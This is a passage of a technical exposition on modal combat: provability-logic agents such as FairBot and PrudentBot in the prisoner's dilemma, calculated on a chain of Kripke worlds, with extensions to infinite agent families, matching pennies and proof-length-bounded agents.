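and by Löb's theorem PA proves A ↔ B. If A and B stood outside the boxes, this argument would fail, because the *provability* of A ↔ B does not allow PA to conclude that A ↔ B. Barasz and colleagues reach the same result by applying soundness to the uniqueness theorem of GL.

*A primer on provability logic* extends both theorems to several equations with several unknowns. One comment on it gives a proof that solves the equations one at a time and substitutes each solution into the rest, much as with simultaneous equations in school algebra.

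### From two formulas to one closed formula

Let X and Y be modal agents with formulas φ_X and φ_Y. X may refer to lower-ranked agents X₁, …, X_m, and Y to lower-ranked agents Y₁, …, Y_n. Theorem 4.7 of Barasz and colleagues shows how to obtain a closed formula that PA proves equivalent to "X cooperates with Y".

1. **Write down the two equations.** By the definition of a modal agent, PA proves
 [X(Y) = C] ↔ φ_X([Y(X) = C], [Y(X₁) = C], …, [Y(X_m) = C]) and
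 [Y(X) = C] ↔ φ_Y([X(Y) = C], [X(Y₁) = C], …, [X(Y_n) = C]).
2. **Solve the side matches.** Besides X against Y, the equations mention only matches in which one of the two faces a lower-ranked agent. We work these out first by the same method and put their closed formulas into the equations. The process ends because each side match has a smaller sum of ranks, and two agents of rank 0 have no side matches.
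3. **Substitute.** We put the right-hand side of Y's equation in place of [Y(X) = C] in X's equation. This leaves a single unknown, *s*, for "X cooperates with Y", and an equation of the form *s* ↔ φ_X(φ_Y(*s*, …), …).
4. **Find the fixed point.** The unknown stands inside boxes, because both formulas are fully modalized. The fixed point theorem therefore gives a closed formula ψ that solves the equation.
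5. **Use uniqueness.** The sentence [X(Y) = C] solves the same equation, so PA proves [X(Y) = C] ↔ ψ.

For example, suppose PrudentBot plays FairBot. PrudentBot's formula includes one side match, FairBot against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates there exactly when PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, so the closed formula for that match is □⊥. Substituting this into the second half of PrudentBot's formula gives □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥). The part inside the box is a tautology, so this half always holds, and PrudentBot's condition reduces to □[FB(PB) = C]. FairBot's condition is □[PB(FB) = C]. If *s* stands for PB(FB) = C, combining the two conditions gives *s* ↔ □□*s*, whose solution is ⊤. PA therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, which meets FairBot's condition, so FairBot cooperates as well.

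Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first condition holds, because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. The side match is now CooperateBot against DefectBot, where CooperateBot's formula is ⊤, so the second condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊤). This simplifies to □□⊥, the statement that PA+1 is inconsistent. That statement is false, so PrudentBot defects. PA cannot prove that PrudentBot defects, but PA+2 can, because its extra axiom is ¬□□⊥.

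In both examples we can read the outcome off the closed formula. Longer formulas require a systematic method, which evaluates them on a chain of worlds. The calculation doesn't depend on the agents' programming language or on how text is coded as numbers. We can also find ψ without searching for proofs, even though an agent's formula refers to proofs of any length.

By definition, a modal agent's formula can refer only to what others do. Barasz and colleagues prove that letting it also refer to the agent's own action adds no new agents. For example, an agent might cooperate exactly when PA proves that both players cooperate. If *p* means that this agent cooperates and *q* means that its opponent does, then *p* ↔ □(*p* ∧ *q*). The solution is *p* ↔ □*q*, because □*q* implies □□*q* and hence □(□*q* ∧ *q*). This is FairBot's formula, so requiring a proof of mutual cooperation is no stricter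 than requiring a proof of the opponent's cooperation.

### Modal agents respond only to behavior

The theorem about matches requires both players to be modal agents, but part of the result still holds when a modal agent plays against an arbitrary agent. Barasz and colleagues call two agents Y and Z behaviorally equivalent if, for every opponent, PA proves that they act alike. Theorem 4.8 states that a modal agent X acts the same way against both. X's formula refers to Y only through Y's actions against X and against certain simpler agents. PA proves that Z acts the same way in those matches, so replacing Y with Z leaves the value of X's formula unchanged.

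CliqueBot fails this test. Let K be a CliqueBot, and let K′ be a copy with spaces added to its own text but not to the text it looks for. Like K, K′ cooperates only with opponents whose text is exactly K's, so PA proves that K and K′ act alike against everyone. But K cooperates with K and defects against K′. So CliqueBot is not a modal agent, and no GL formula can describe it.

This gives a precise sense in which FairBot avoids CliqueBot's brittleness. A programmer can rewrite FairBot's opponent in any way that PA can prove harmless, and FairBot's action will not change. The condition about PA matters because modal agents can treat two players differently even if those players always make the same moves. For example, an agent that ignores its opponent and cooperates exactly if □⊥ is true always defects, as DefectBot does, but PA cannot prove that it does. The contrary agent cooperates with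 DefectBot, because PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it defects against this other agent.

A further theorem shows that any modal agent of rank 0 that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Let X be such an agent and φ its formula. CooperateBot provably cooperates with X, so X's action against it is φ(⊤). FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves this, it also proves that the proof exists, and therefore that FairBot cooperates with X. X's action against FairBot is then also φ(⊤). X cannot distinguish the two because a rank-0 formula cannot refer to the opponent's action against a third agent. This is why PrudentBot's formula must refer to its opponent's action against DefectBot.

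Conversely, if two modal agents act differently against some modal opponent, either of them can lose points because of the difference. Barasz and colleagues state that there is then another modal opponent that cooperates with the first agent and defects against the second. We can swap the roles, so neither agent does at least as well as the other against every modal opponent. One such opponent is TrollBot, which cooperates with an agent exactly when PA proves that the agent cooperates with *DefectBot*.

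### JustBot and opponents outside the class

An agent can be safe against every modal agent and still lose to a simple program. Barasz and colleagues show this with JustBot, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot uses the same condition, so PA proves that JustBot and FairBot always act alike. Their texts differ because JustBot refers to FairBot's code where FairBot refers to its own.

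Suppose X is a modal agent and JustBot cooperates with it. Then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so X does cooperate with FairBot. Since X responds only to behavior, it also cooperates with JustBot. Therefore, no modal agent can exploit JustBot.

Let X be a program that compares its opponent's text with FairBot's, cooperates if they match, and defects otherwise. PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with X. X defects because JustBot's text differs from FairBot's. JustBot gets 0 points and X gets 3.

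FairBot and PrudentBot do not share this weakness, because they cooperate only if they can prove that the opponent cooperates with *them*. No agent definable by a formula of arithmetic can exploit them. JustBot's safety depends on its opponents ignoring details of its text, which the theory gives no reason to expect of an arbitrary program.

### Infinite families of agents

Ranks rule out an agent whose definition refers to another agent, which refers to another, without end. Some of these endless families would be harmless. *fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case* describes ProcrastinationBots, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. ProcrastinationBot *N* cooperates if PA+*N* proves that its opponent cooperates with ProcrastinationBot *N* + 1. All ProcrastinationBots cooperate with each other. Kramár (2015), in *Infinite Modal Combat*, adds that if all members of a family use the same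 formula, each is equivalent to an ordinary modal agent that refers to itself instead of the others.

Kramár also tried to show that infinite families in general go too far, with an example based on the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. CollatzBot 1 cooperates with everyone. For any other *N*, CollatzBot *N* cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against the CollatzBot whose number comes next in the Collatz sequence. ProveCollatzBot *N* cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that CollatzBot *N* and ProveCollatzBot *N* + 1 both cooperate with that opponent. Kramár writes that ProveCollatzBot 1 cooperates with itself only if it can prove the Collatz conjecture. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so he concludes that nobody can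 calculate this match, and he rejects agents of this form.

Read literally, the printed code does not have this effect. CollatzBot 2 cooperates exactly when PA has no proof of a certain sentence. PA never proves that a sentence has no proof in PA, so it never proves that CollatzBot 2 cooperates, and ProveCollatzBot 2 defects against everyone. PA therefore cannot prove that ProveCollatzBot 2 cooperates, so ProveCollatzBot 1 also defects against everyone, whether or not the Collatz conjecture is true.

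Kramár's worry is still sound, because a simpler family does tie an outcome to an open conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Let GoldbachBot *N* defect if *N* is a counterexample. Otherwise, it cooperates exactly when PA proves that GoldbachBot *N* + 1 cooperates with the same opponent.

- If there is a counterexample, the GoldbachBot with that number defects. PA then has no proof that it cooperates, so the GoldbachBot before it defects as well, and so on down to GoldbachBot 1.
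- If PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then PA also proves that all GoldbachBots cooperate if there is a proof that they all do. By Löb's theorem they all cooperate, including GoldbachBot 1.

Showing that GoldbachBot 1 cooperates would prove Goldbach's conjecture, and showing that it defects would establish that PA cannot prove the conjecture. A match between two modal agents cannot depend on an open conjecture in this way, because their equations contain only finitely many agents and the fixed point theorem always produces a closed formula.

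Kramár described an infinite family of agents called EvenBot, which act differently from every ordinary modal agent. He believed a program could evaluate them quickly, but noted that their definition still needed work. He did not know whether any natural extension of the theory would admit such agents while excluding those whose behavior nobody can calculate.

### Agents that reason about all opponents

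PrudentBot tests its opponent against one fixed agent. Barasz and colleagues suggest a more ambitious agent that cooperates with Y exactly when some formal system proves that Y cooperates with it and that Y is unexploitable. Whether Y is unexploitable depends on how Y acts against *all* agents. GL cannot express "all", so the suggested agent is not modal. Barasz and colleagues list how to study such agents as an open problem.

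Adding "for all" and "there is" to GL removes much of what the theorem about matches relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to add them. In the first, they range over propositions, and Shavrukov proved in 1997 that no program can decide which formulas of the resulting logic are valid for PA. In the second, they range over the objects of arithmetic. Montagna showed in 1984 that the straightforward version of this logic lacks the fixed point property, so an equation may have no solution in its language. This version also fails to capture all that PA can prove about provability. Vardanyan proved two years later that no reasonable set of axioms can capture it all, because no program can list the valid formulas.

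These results concern whole logics, so we may still be able to calculate outcomes for particular agents with quantifiers. Borges and Joosten also found a weaker fragment with quantifiers that is decidable, but its only connective is "and", so it can't express agents such as PrudentBot, which need "not" and "if".

### Recognising a modal agent from its code

We need the agents' formulas to apply the theorem about matches. Players in open-source game theory receive source code instead, and no program can always tell which formula a piece of code satisfies. CooperateBot, the simplest modal agent, is enough to show this. For any sentence *p* of arithmetic, we can define an agent that ignores its opponent and cooperates if and only if *p* is true. This agent is behaviorally equivalent to CooperateBot exactly when PA proves *p*. A program that could always tell whether an agent is equivalent to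 CooperateBot would therefore decide which sentences PA proves, which is impossible. Saitou and Noguchi note that the same is true of much weaker theories.

The same difficulty arises when the players are programs instead of formulas. The opponent Z from the halting argument is a program that runs M and cooperates if M stops, and PA proves it equivalent to CooperateBot exactly when M stops. The difficulty also arises with FairBot. If an agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates and *p* is true, then it satisfies FairBot's formula only if PA proves *p*.

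A program can still confirm some cases by searching for a PA proof that a given agent satisfies a given formula for every opponent. If it finds one, it can use that formula to calculate the agent's matches. This works well for code written to follow the formula, since the proof is then usually short. If the search finds nothing, the agent may satisfy a different formula or none, or the proof may be longer than any the program has reached.

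## Calculation: finding the outcome of a match on a chain of worlds

We can find out how two modal agents act against each other by filling in a table from their formulas, without searching for proofs or working out the closed formula for the match. Logicians call the rows worlds. We number them 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let each world see all the worlds with lower numbers, so world 3 sees worlds 2, 1 and 0, and world 0 sees none.

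Every formula is either true or false at each world. ⊤ is true everywhere, ⊥ is false everywhere, and "and", "or" and "not" have their usual meanings within a world. Only boxes depend on other worlds. The formula □*p* is true at a world if *p* is true at every world it sees. World 0 sees no worlds, so every formula of the form □*p* is true there, even □⊥.

This arrangement is an example of a Kripke frame, named after the logician Saul Kripke. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* defines a frame as a set of possible worlds with a relation that determines which worlds are visible from which. For provability logic the relation must be transitive, meaning that if one world sees a second, it also sees everything the second one sees. The chain meets this condition.

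### Filling in the table

1. Write down the equations for both agents' actions, and for any side matches against lower-ranked agents.
2. At world 0, count every box as true and work out the actions.
3. At each later world, count a box as true if it was true at the previous world and the formula inside it was true there too. Otherwise count it as false. Then work out the actions again.
4. Stop when no box changes from one world to the next. The actions at that point are the ones the agents really take.

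The calculation is not circular. Whether a boxed formula is true at a world depends only on lower worlds. The agents' actions at that world depend only on which boxed formulas are true there, because every variable in a modal agent's formula is inside a box.

FairBot's equation against a copy of itself is [FB(FB) = C] ↔ □[FB(FB) = C]. Its equation against DefectBot is [FB(DB) = C] ↔ □[DB(FB) = C]. The formula inside this box is false at every world.

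| World | □[FB(FB) = C] | FairBot against FairBot | □[DB(FB) = C] | FairBot against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | true | C |
| 1 | true | C | false | D |
| 2 | true | C | false | D |

Two FairBots cooperate at every world. They cooperate at world 0 because every box is true there, and at each later world because they cooperate at all the worlds below it. The table needs no separate appeal to Löb's theorem, which is built into the order of the worlds. FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, but it defects at world 1 and every later world.

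### Why the settled value is the true one

Everything that GL proves is true at every world of the chain. Löb's axiom, □(□*p* → *p*) → □*p*, is the one that takes some work to check. Suppose □*p* is false at some world. Then *p* is false somewhere below it, and we can pick the lowest world where *p* is false. At that world □*p* is true, because *p* is true at all the worlds below, so □*p* → *p* is false. This makes □(□*p* → *p*) false at the original world, so the axiom is true there.

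By the fixed point theorem, there is a closed formula ψ for the match that GL proves to be a solution of the agents' equation, so ψ solves the equation at every world. The table also solves it, and the equation allows only one value at each world, so the column for an agent's action lists ψ's truth values. We still have to show that the value ψ settles on is its value in ordinary arithmetic.

Let □ᵐ⊥ stand for ⊥ with *m* boxes in front of it. □⊥ is true only at world 0, □□⊥ is true only at worlds 0 and 1, and □ᵐ⊥ is true at exactly the worlds numbered below *m*. These formulas are all false in the standard model, because each states that PA or one of the theories PA+*n* is inconsistent. So □ᵐ⊥ has its true value from world *m* onwards. Bou and Joosten (2011), in *The closed fragment of IL is PSPACE hard*, cite a theorem that every closed formula of GL is provably equivalent to a combination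 of such formulas, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The whole combination therefore has its true value from the world numbered by its largest *m* onwards, because every part does.

The earlier worlds are used to work out which theories prove an outcome. World 0 represents the case in which PA is inconsistent, and each later world *n* the case in which PA+*n* is inconsistent but the weaker theories in the sequence are consistent. PA cannot rule out any of these cases. The extra axiom of PA+1 rules out world 0, and PA+2 also rules out world 1. So PA+*n* proves an outcome exactly when the table shows it at world *n* and at every later world. For example, PA proves that two FairBots cooperate, but PA+1 is needed to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

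We can also read a closed formula off the table. FairBot's column against DefectBot is C, D, D, …, so FairBot cooperates only at world 0 and the formula for its cooperation is □⊥. The contrary agent from the previous section has the same column against its copy, so its formula is also □⊥, which took four lines to derive there.

### How many worlds are needed

Going up the chain, □*p* can change truth value at most once, from true to false. If □*p* is false at some world, then *p* is false at a world below it. All higher worlds also see that lower world, so □*p* is false at them too.

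Suppose the equations for a match contain *b* different boxed formulas, including boxes inside other boxes and boxes from side matches. All of them are true at world 0. Each row of the table determines the next, so if no box changes between two consecutive rows, no box ever changes again. Until then, at least one box switches to false at each step, and there are only *b* boxes to switch, so the whole table has settled by world *b*.

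Both rows must agree on the boxes. Agreement on the actions is not enough, as PrudentBot's match with CooperateBot shows. The table shows only PrudentBot's second condition, because the first, a proof that CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot, holds at every world.

| World | □⊥ | □(¬□⊥ → ¬[CB(DB) = C]) | PrudentBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | false | true | C | C |
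| 2 | false | false | D | C |
| 3 | false | false | D | C |

CooperateBot never defects, so the formula inside the longer box is true only at world 0, where □⊥ is true. World 1 sees only world 0, so the box is still true there, but it becomes false at world 2. PrudentBot therefore defects, though anyone who stopped at world 1 because the actions had repeated would conclude that it cooperates. The table confirms the claim by Barasz and colleagues that PA+2 proves PrudentBot defects, and it also shows that PA+1 does not prove this.

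### PrudentBot against FairBot

For PrudentBot against FairBot, we also need the side match between FairBot and DefectBot, which we have already worked out.

| World | FairBot against DefectBot | □(¬□⊥ → ¬[FB(DB) = C]) | PrudentBot against FairBot | FairBot against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | true | C | C |
| 1 | D | true | C | C |
| 2 | D | true | C | C |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, but it still passes PrudentBot's test there. ¬□⊥ is false at world 0, so the implication inside the longer box is true. That box is therefore true everywhere, and FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate at every world for the same reason that two FairBots do.

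If PrudentBot used PA in both halves of its formula, the box would be □¬[FB(DB) = C]. This box would cover world 0, which PA+1 excludes. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, so the box would be false from world 1 onwards and PrudentBot would defect against FairBot. PrudentBot would also defect against itself, because it too cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 and at no other world.

### Agents that cooperate by default

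FairBot defects unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Reversing this default gives an agent U that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects: [U(X) = C] ↔ ¬□¬[X(U) = C]. U seems more trusting than FairBot, and one might expect the two to cooperate with each other.

| World | □[U(FB) = C] | FairBot | □¬[FB(U) = C] | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | true | D |
| 1 | false | D | false | C |
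| 2 | false | D | false | C |

FairBot defects and U cooperates, so FairBot gets 3 points and U gets 0. PA+1 proves this outcome, but PA does not. U cooperates because a certain proof does not exist, and PA can never prove that a proof doesn't exist, so FairBot never finds a proof that U cooperates.

This calculation applies only to the unlimited agents. Their limited versions, DupocBot and CupodBot, need a separate proof. In a note added to their paper in 2021, Barasz and colleagues wrote that limited versions of its results "have yet to be proved".

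The next table shows the first agent's action at each world in more matches. TrollBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot.

| Agent and opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Weakest theory that proves the final action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | PA |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | PA+1 |
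| U against U | D | D | D | D | PA |
| U against CooperateBot | D | C | C | C | PA+1 |
| TrollBot against TrollBot | C | C | D | D | PA+2 |

Two copies of U defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. If *d* stands for "U defects against U", the equation is *d* ↔ □*d*, which has the same form as the equation for cooperation between two FairBots. In both matches, the agents take the action that requires a proof.

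Arbital's *Modal combat*, an online introduction to the subject, leaves TrollBot's match against itself as an exercise. It also works out FairBot's match against an agent that cooperates exactly when PA does *not* prove that its opponent cooperates. On the chain, this agent's actions are D, D, C, C, … and FairBot's are C, D, D, D, …, so the agent cooperates and FairBot defects. The agent's sequence corresponds to the closed formula ¬□□⊥, and Arbital's formula simplifies to this. Arbital mistakenly calls the formula "arithmetically false". It is true, because it states that PA+1 is consistent. Arbital's conclusion that FairBot defects is still right.

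### Why these formulas are easy

Deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete in general, which means that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. All known methods for such problems can take exponentially long. Bou and Joosten report that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even for formulas with a single variable. But for formulas without variables, they cite an algorithm by Chagrov and Rybakov that runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the formula's length. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, cites the same results.

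The chain of worlds helps to explain the difference. To test a formula with variables, we have to consider finite branching trees of worlds, where each variable may be true at some worlds and false at others. A closed formula, which has no variables, can distinguish two worlds in a tree only by the length of the longest path below each. A world whose longest path has *n* steps has worlds of every smaller length below it, so a closed formula has the same value there as at world *n* of the chain, and we can test it on the chain instead of on all the trees.

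*A primer on provability logic* mentions only the PSPACE result, which it says "sounds pretty bad", and suggests that the formulas of interest may be short enough that this doesn't matter. Calculating matches is less of a worry for a better reason, which is that the formula for the outcome of a match between two given agents has no variables left.

However, the polynomial bound depends on the length of the closed formula, which can be much longer than the two agents' formulas. Filling in the table avoids this because we never write the closed formula down. With *b* boxes, the values settle after at most *b* + 1 rows, and each row takes one pass through the equations. Side matches do not change this much, since there are at most as many of them as pairs of agents in the two definitions.

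Some logics of this kind remain hard even without variables. Bou and Joosten study an extension of GL that can also express that one theory interprets another (roughly, that the first can reproduce the second's reasoning in translation). In the basic version of this logic, deciding formulas without variables is still PSPACE-hard. Pakhomov considers a logic with infinitely many boxes, which stand for stronger and stronger notions of provability. Deciding its variable-free formulas is PSPACE-complete, but takes only polynomial time if we fix the number of different boxes in advance. Agents defined in richer logics might therefore be much harder to evaluate than modal agents.

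Designing a modal agent is also harder than evaluating one. In *Modal SAT*, Garrabrant asks for a modal agent that scores as many points as possible in single games against a given list of opponents. He turns this into the yes-or-no question of whether any modal agent defects against certain opponents and gets certain opponents to cooperate with it. He states that this problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also yield one for many famous problems that have no known polynomial-time method. In the introduction, he promises to give the proof later. He still expected that a program could solve practical cases quickly.

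### The program that checked the paper

Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, two of the six people behind the 2014 paper, wrote a program that calculates how two modal agents act against each other and published it in a repository called klao/provability. According to the paper, the program checked the paper's results. According to the primer, it was also efficient enough to verify the paper's examples.

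A program of this kind checks individual examples, one pair of formulas at a time. It can confirm that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot. It cannot confirm that PrudentBot is unexploitable, which is a claim about every possible opponent, or check the theorem about all rank-0 agents that cooperate with FairBot. Those results depend on the written proofs. Even for single matches, the output is only as reliable as the code and the theory that connects the chain to arithmetic, but the examples are small enough that a reader can check the program's answers by hand.

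### WaitFairBot and the limits of foresight

The chain also lets us prove things about all modal agents at once. Barasz and colleagues define a family of agents called WaitFairBot, one for each number *K*. WaitFairBot_K, or W for short, cooperates with X exactly when

¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(W) = C]).

The first part is false at worlds 0 to *K*, so W defects there whatever its opponent does. From world *K* + 1 onwards, it cooperates as long as X has cooperated at every lower world numbered *K* or above. W therefore behaves like DefectBot up to world *K* and then like a FairBot that ignores the worlds below *K*.

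Barasz and colleagues state that a modal agent that defects against DefectBot cannot achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once *K* is large enough. They left out the proof because it "ballooned this section out of proportion", but we have already established most of what it needs. Suppose X is such an agent, and its action against DefectBot settles on D at world *n*. We choose *K* to be at least *n*. Up to world *K*, WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone, as DefectBot does. X's boxes at world *K* depend only on lower worlds, so X acts there as it would against DefectBot, and defects. WaitFairBot_K can cooperate at a later world only if X cooperates at world *K*, so it defects at every world after *K*.

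A footnote in the paper sketches a proof of the stronger claim that X also defects against W, but this is not true of every modal agent. Suppose X cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against *CooperateBot*. X defects against DefectBot, because PA proves that DefectBot defects against CooperateBot. WaitFairBot_K cooperates with CooperateBot, but only from world *K* + 1 onwards. X therefore defects against W until world *K* + 1 and cooperates from world *K* + 2, by which time W has settled on defection. X gets 0 points and W gets 3. The claim in the main text still holds, because the two do not cooperate with each other.

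For any single *K*, we can build an agent that does better. A FairBot that looks for proofs in PA+(*K* + 1) instead of PA cooperates at all worlds up to *K* + 1, which is long enough for WaitFairBot_K to start cooperating. The two then cooperate at every later world, and this FairBot still eventually defects against DefectBot. But it fails against WaitFairBot_(K+1), which waits one world longer. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection against an unresponsive opponent at some fixed world, and some WaitFairBot becomes responsive only after that. Barasz and colleagues describe this as a "finite amount of predictive power" and count it as one obstacle to calling any modal agent optimal.

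How much this matters depends on which opponents one expects to meet. Barasz and colleagues argue that PrudentBot may be good enough against the modal agents it is likely to face, some of which ignore their opponents while others respond meaningfully to predictions. They do not know how to make this argument precise. WaitFairBot is an odd opponent by this standard, since its delay serves only to outlast the other player.

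### Matching pennies has no equilibrium

Boxes change only once, and this causes more trouble in other games. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The ordinary game has an equilibrium in which both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. In *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, Mennen proves that no equilibrium exists when each player submits a modal agent, even if the players pick their agents at random.

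The definition of a modal agent carries over, with one formula for each possible move. The agent's action is still a combination of boxes, each of which changes truth value at most once along the chain, so the action changes only finitely many times, whatever the other player does. Mennen uses this to construct an opponent called PerseveranceBot, which at each world after the first makes the move that would have beaten its opponent's move at the world just below. A modal agent eventually settles on one move, and PerseveranceBot beats it from the next world on.

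PerseveranceBot is not a modal agent itself, because its formula would need a separate clause for each of infinitely many worlds. But a modal agent can imitate it up to any chosen world *N* and then repeat its last move for ever. This is possible because GL can refer to individual worlds. The formula ¬□ᵏ⊥ ∧ □ᵏ⁺¹⊥ is true only at world *k*, so if *q* means "the opponent plays heads", then

□((¬□ᵏ⊥ ∧ □ᵏ⁺¹⊥) → *q*)

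is true at worlds above *k* exactly when the opponent played heads at world *k*. Given any finite set of modal agents, together with the simpler agents they refer to, we can choose *N* so large that all their matches with PerseveranceBot have settled by then. The imitation then beats every agent in the set.

Suppose player 1 picks a modal agent at random, with any probabilities. There are infinitely many modal agents, but we can put them in a numbered list, so some finite set of them must account for more than 99% of the probability. Player 2 can submit one agent that beats this whole set and win more than 99% of the time. The same argument works for any percentage below 100 (Mennen writes 1 − ε) and with the players' roles exchanged. In an equilibrium, neither player could do better by switching, so each would have to win with probability 1. They can't both do that, so there is no equilibrium.

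Mennen attributes the problem to the fact that the players can randomise but their agents cannot. He therefore defines agents that choose between finitely many sets of probabilities for their moves, depending on what they can prove about the probabilities of the other players' moves. These proofs concern inequalities between polynomials, and the probabilities must be algebraic numbers (solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients). PA can prove or disprove every such inequality, so the chain method still works. With these agents, every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium, provided the payoffs are algebraic. Each player can submit an agent that ignores the others and plays its part in an equilibrium of the ordinary game. In matching pennies, for example, both agents toss a fair coin.

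Mennen also found a use for the worlds that have no effect on the outcome. Suppose two players who cannot communicate want to decide at random which of them will exploit the other. Player 1 picks at random from a set of agents that act differently at the lowest worlds. Player 2's agent reads this pattern through its boxes and makes the corresponding move at higher worlds. The pattern concerns only what player 1's agent would do if PA, or a slightly stronger theory, were inconsistent, so player 1 loses nothing by using it as a signal. This method lets independent players achieve any joint probability distribution over their moves. The result need not be an equilibrium, because a player may do better by submitting DefectBot and ignoring the signal.

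### Playing by calculation

Since a match between modal agents is easy to calculate, we could write a program that calculates it and acts on the result. Suppose each player in a tournament publishes a GL formula. A program that contains FairBot's formula, which we can call the FairBot evaluator, reads its opponent's formula, fills in the table, and outputs FairBot's action from the last row. We can write an evaluator for any other modal agent in the same way. These programs always halt and don't need a halting oracle. When two of them meet, they make the same moves as the modal agents whose formulas they contain.

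Even so, the FairBot evaluator does not satisfy FairBot's definition, as the match with U shows. FairBot defects against U because PA cannot prove that U cooperates, so the table for FairBot and U gives D, and the FairBot evaluator outputs D. But the U evaluator is an ordinary program that reads FairBot's formula, outputs C and halts. PA proves every true statement about the output of a program that halts, so it proves that the U evaluator cooperates. By FairBot's definition, the FairBot evaluator should therefore cooperate with the U evaluator.

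U and its evaluator make the same move here, but PA can prove what that move is only for the evaluator. The FairBot evaluator departs from FairBot's definition whenever the opposing modal agent cooperates with FairBot but PA cannot prove that it does. When PA can prove it, as in a match between two FairBots, the definition and the evaluator agree. So the evaluator reproduces the results of matches between ideal players, but statements about those players may not be true of the programs that calculate their moves.

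An evaluator also cannot calculate the outcome when its opponent has no formula, as with CliqueBot or a program that runs an arbitrary computation before it moves. It needs a default move for these cases, and defection is the safe choice. But defecting by default loses the cooperation that FairBot would have achieved with any program that halts and cooperates with it, whatever its code looks like.

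A published formula can also be false. A program could display FairBot's formula and then defect, and a FairBot evaluator that relied on the formula would get 0 points. FairBot is safe from this trick because it uses proofs about what its opponent actually does. The evaluator could regain some of this protection by checking whether its opponent contains an exact copy of an approved evaluator. That check would share the weakness of Howard's subroutine comparison, since two correct evaluators with different code would reject each other.

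Players could instead attach a formal proof about their own code, which the other side can check in finite time. No program could prove that it satisfies FairBot's formula against every opponent, because the halting argument shows that no program does. An evaluator could prove only that it fills in the table correctly for its published formula.

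## Theorems about agents that search only proofs of limited length

Barasz and colleagues claimed in 2014 that their theorems also hold for agents with a limit on proof length, but did not prove it. The claim matters because a limited agent always stops, so someone could in principle run it.

A proof of the claim has to track the lengths of proofs in characters. The argument that two unlimited FairBots cooperate passes from "there is a proof of *p*" to "there is a proof that there is a proof of *p*", and the second proof can be any length. But an agent that searches only proofs of at most *k* characters cannot use a longer one. We therefore have to attach a length to every box, work out how many characters each rule of reasoning adds, and show that the total stays within the limit.

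Limits also change what PA can prove about failed searches. PA cannot prove that a sentence has no proof at all, but it can prove that a sentence has no proof of up to *k* characters whenever that is true, since there are only finitely many texts to check. Results that rely on PA+1, such as those about PrudentBot, therefore need new arguments as well as a count of characters.

### The limited FairBot

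The limited FairBot goes through every text of up to *k* characters and checks whether it is a proof that the opponent cooperates. It outputs C if it finds one and D if it doesn't. Critch called this program FairBot_k in 2016. Later papers call it DupocBot(*k*), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Critch measures proofs in characters instead of lines because a three-line proof can contain a line too long for any computer to store.

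The limit matters even against the simplest opponents. DupocBot(*k*) defects against CooperateBot if *k* is too small for the shortest proof that CooperateBot cooperates. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives a similar example with CupodBot(*k*), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof fits into ten characters, but CupodBot(10⁹) defects because a billion characters (about 200,000 pages) are more than enough to prove that DefectBot defects.

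For every *k*, DupocBot(*k*) never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because PA proves only true sentences. For the same reason, CupodBot(*k*) never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

### Why people expect two of them to defect

Suppose DupocBot(*k*) plays a copy of itself and *k* is very large. Both programs stop, so the match has an outcome, which PA can prove. The obvious proof is a record of the run. But the run may include a search through every text of up to *k* characters, and a record of that search would be far longer than *k* characters, so neither copy could find it. Each copy also seems to need a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on. It therefore looks as though both searches must fail and both copies defect.

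Critch and colleagues put this question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After five minutes discussing it in small groups, about 95% of them predicted that the search would find no proof and the program would defect. The 2022 paper also discusses two other ways people approach such matches. Working up from smaller limits, as one might with a repeated game, doesn't help because DupocBot(*k*) takes no account of what agents with smaller limits do. Saying that both outcomes are possible is wrong because a program that always stops and uses no randomness has only one output.

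The main argument is mistaken because the proof need not contain a record of the search. The sentence "There is a proof of at most *k* characters" is short even when the search for that proof is enormous, since a limit of a trillion takes only 40 digits in binary. A proof in PA can use this sentence and the program's text without going through the search.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

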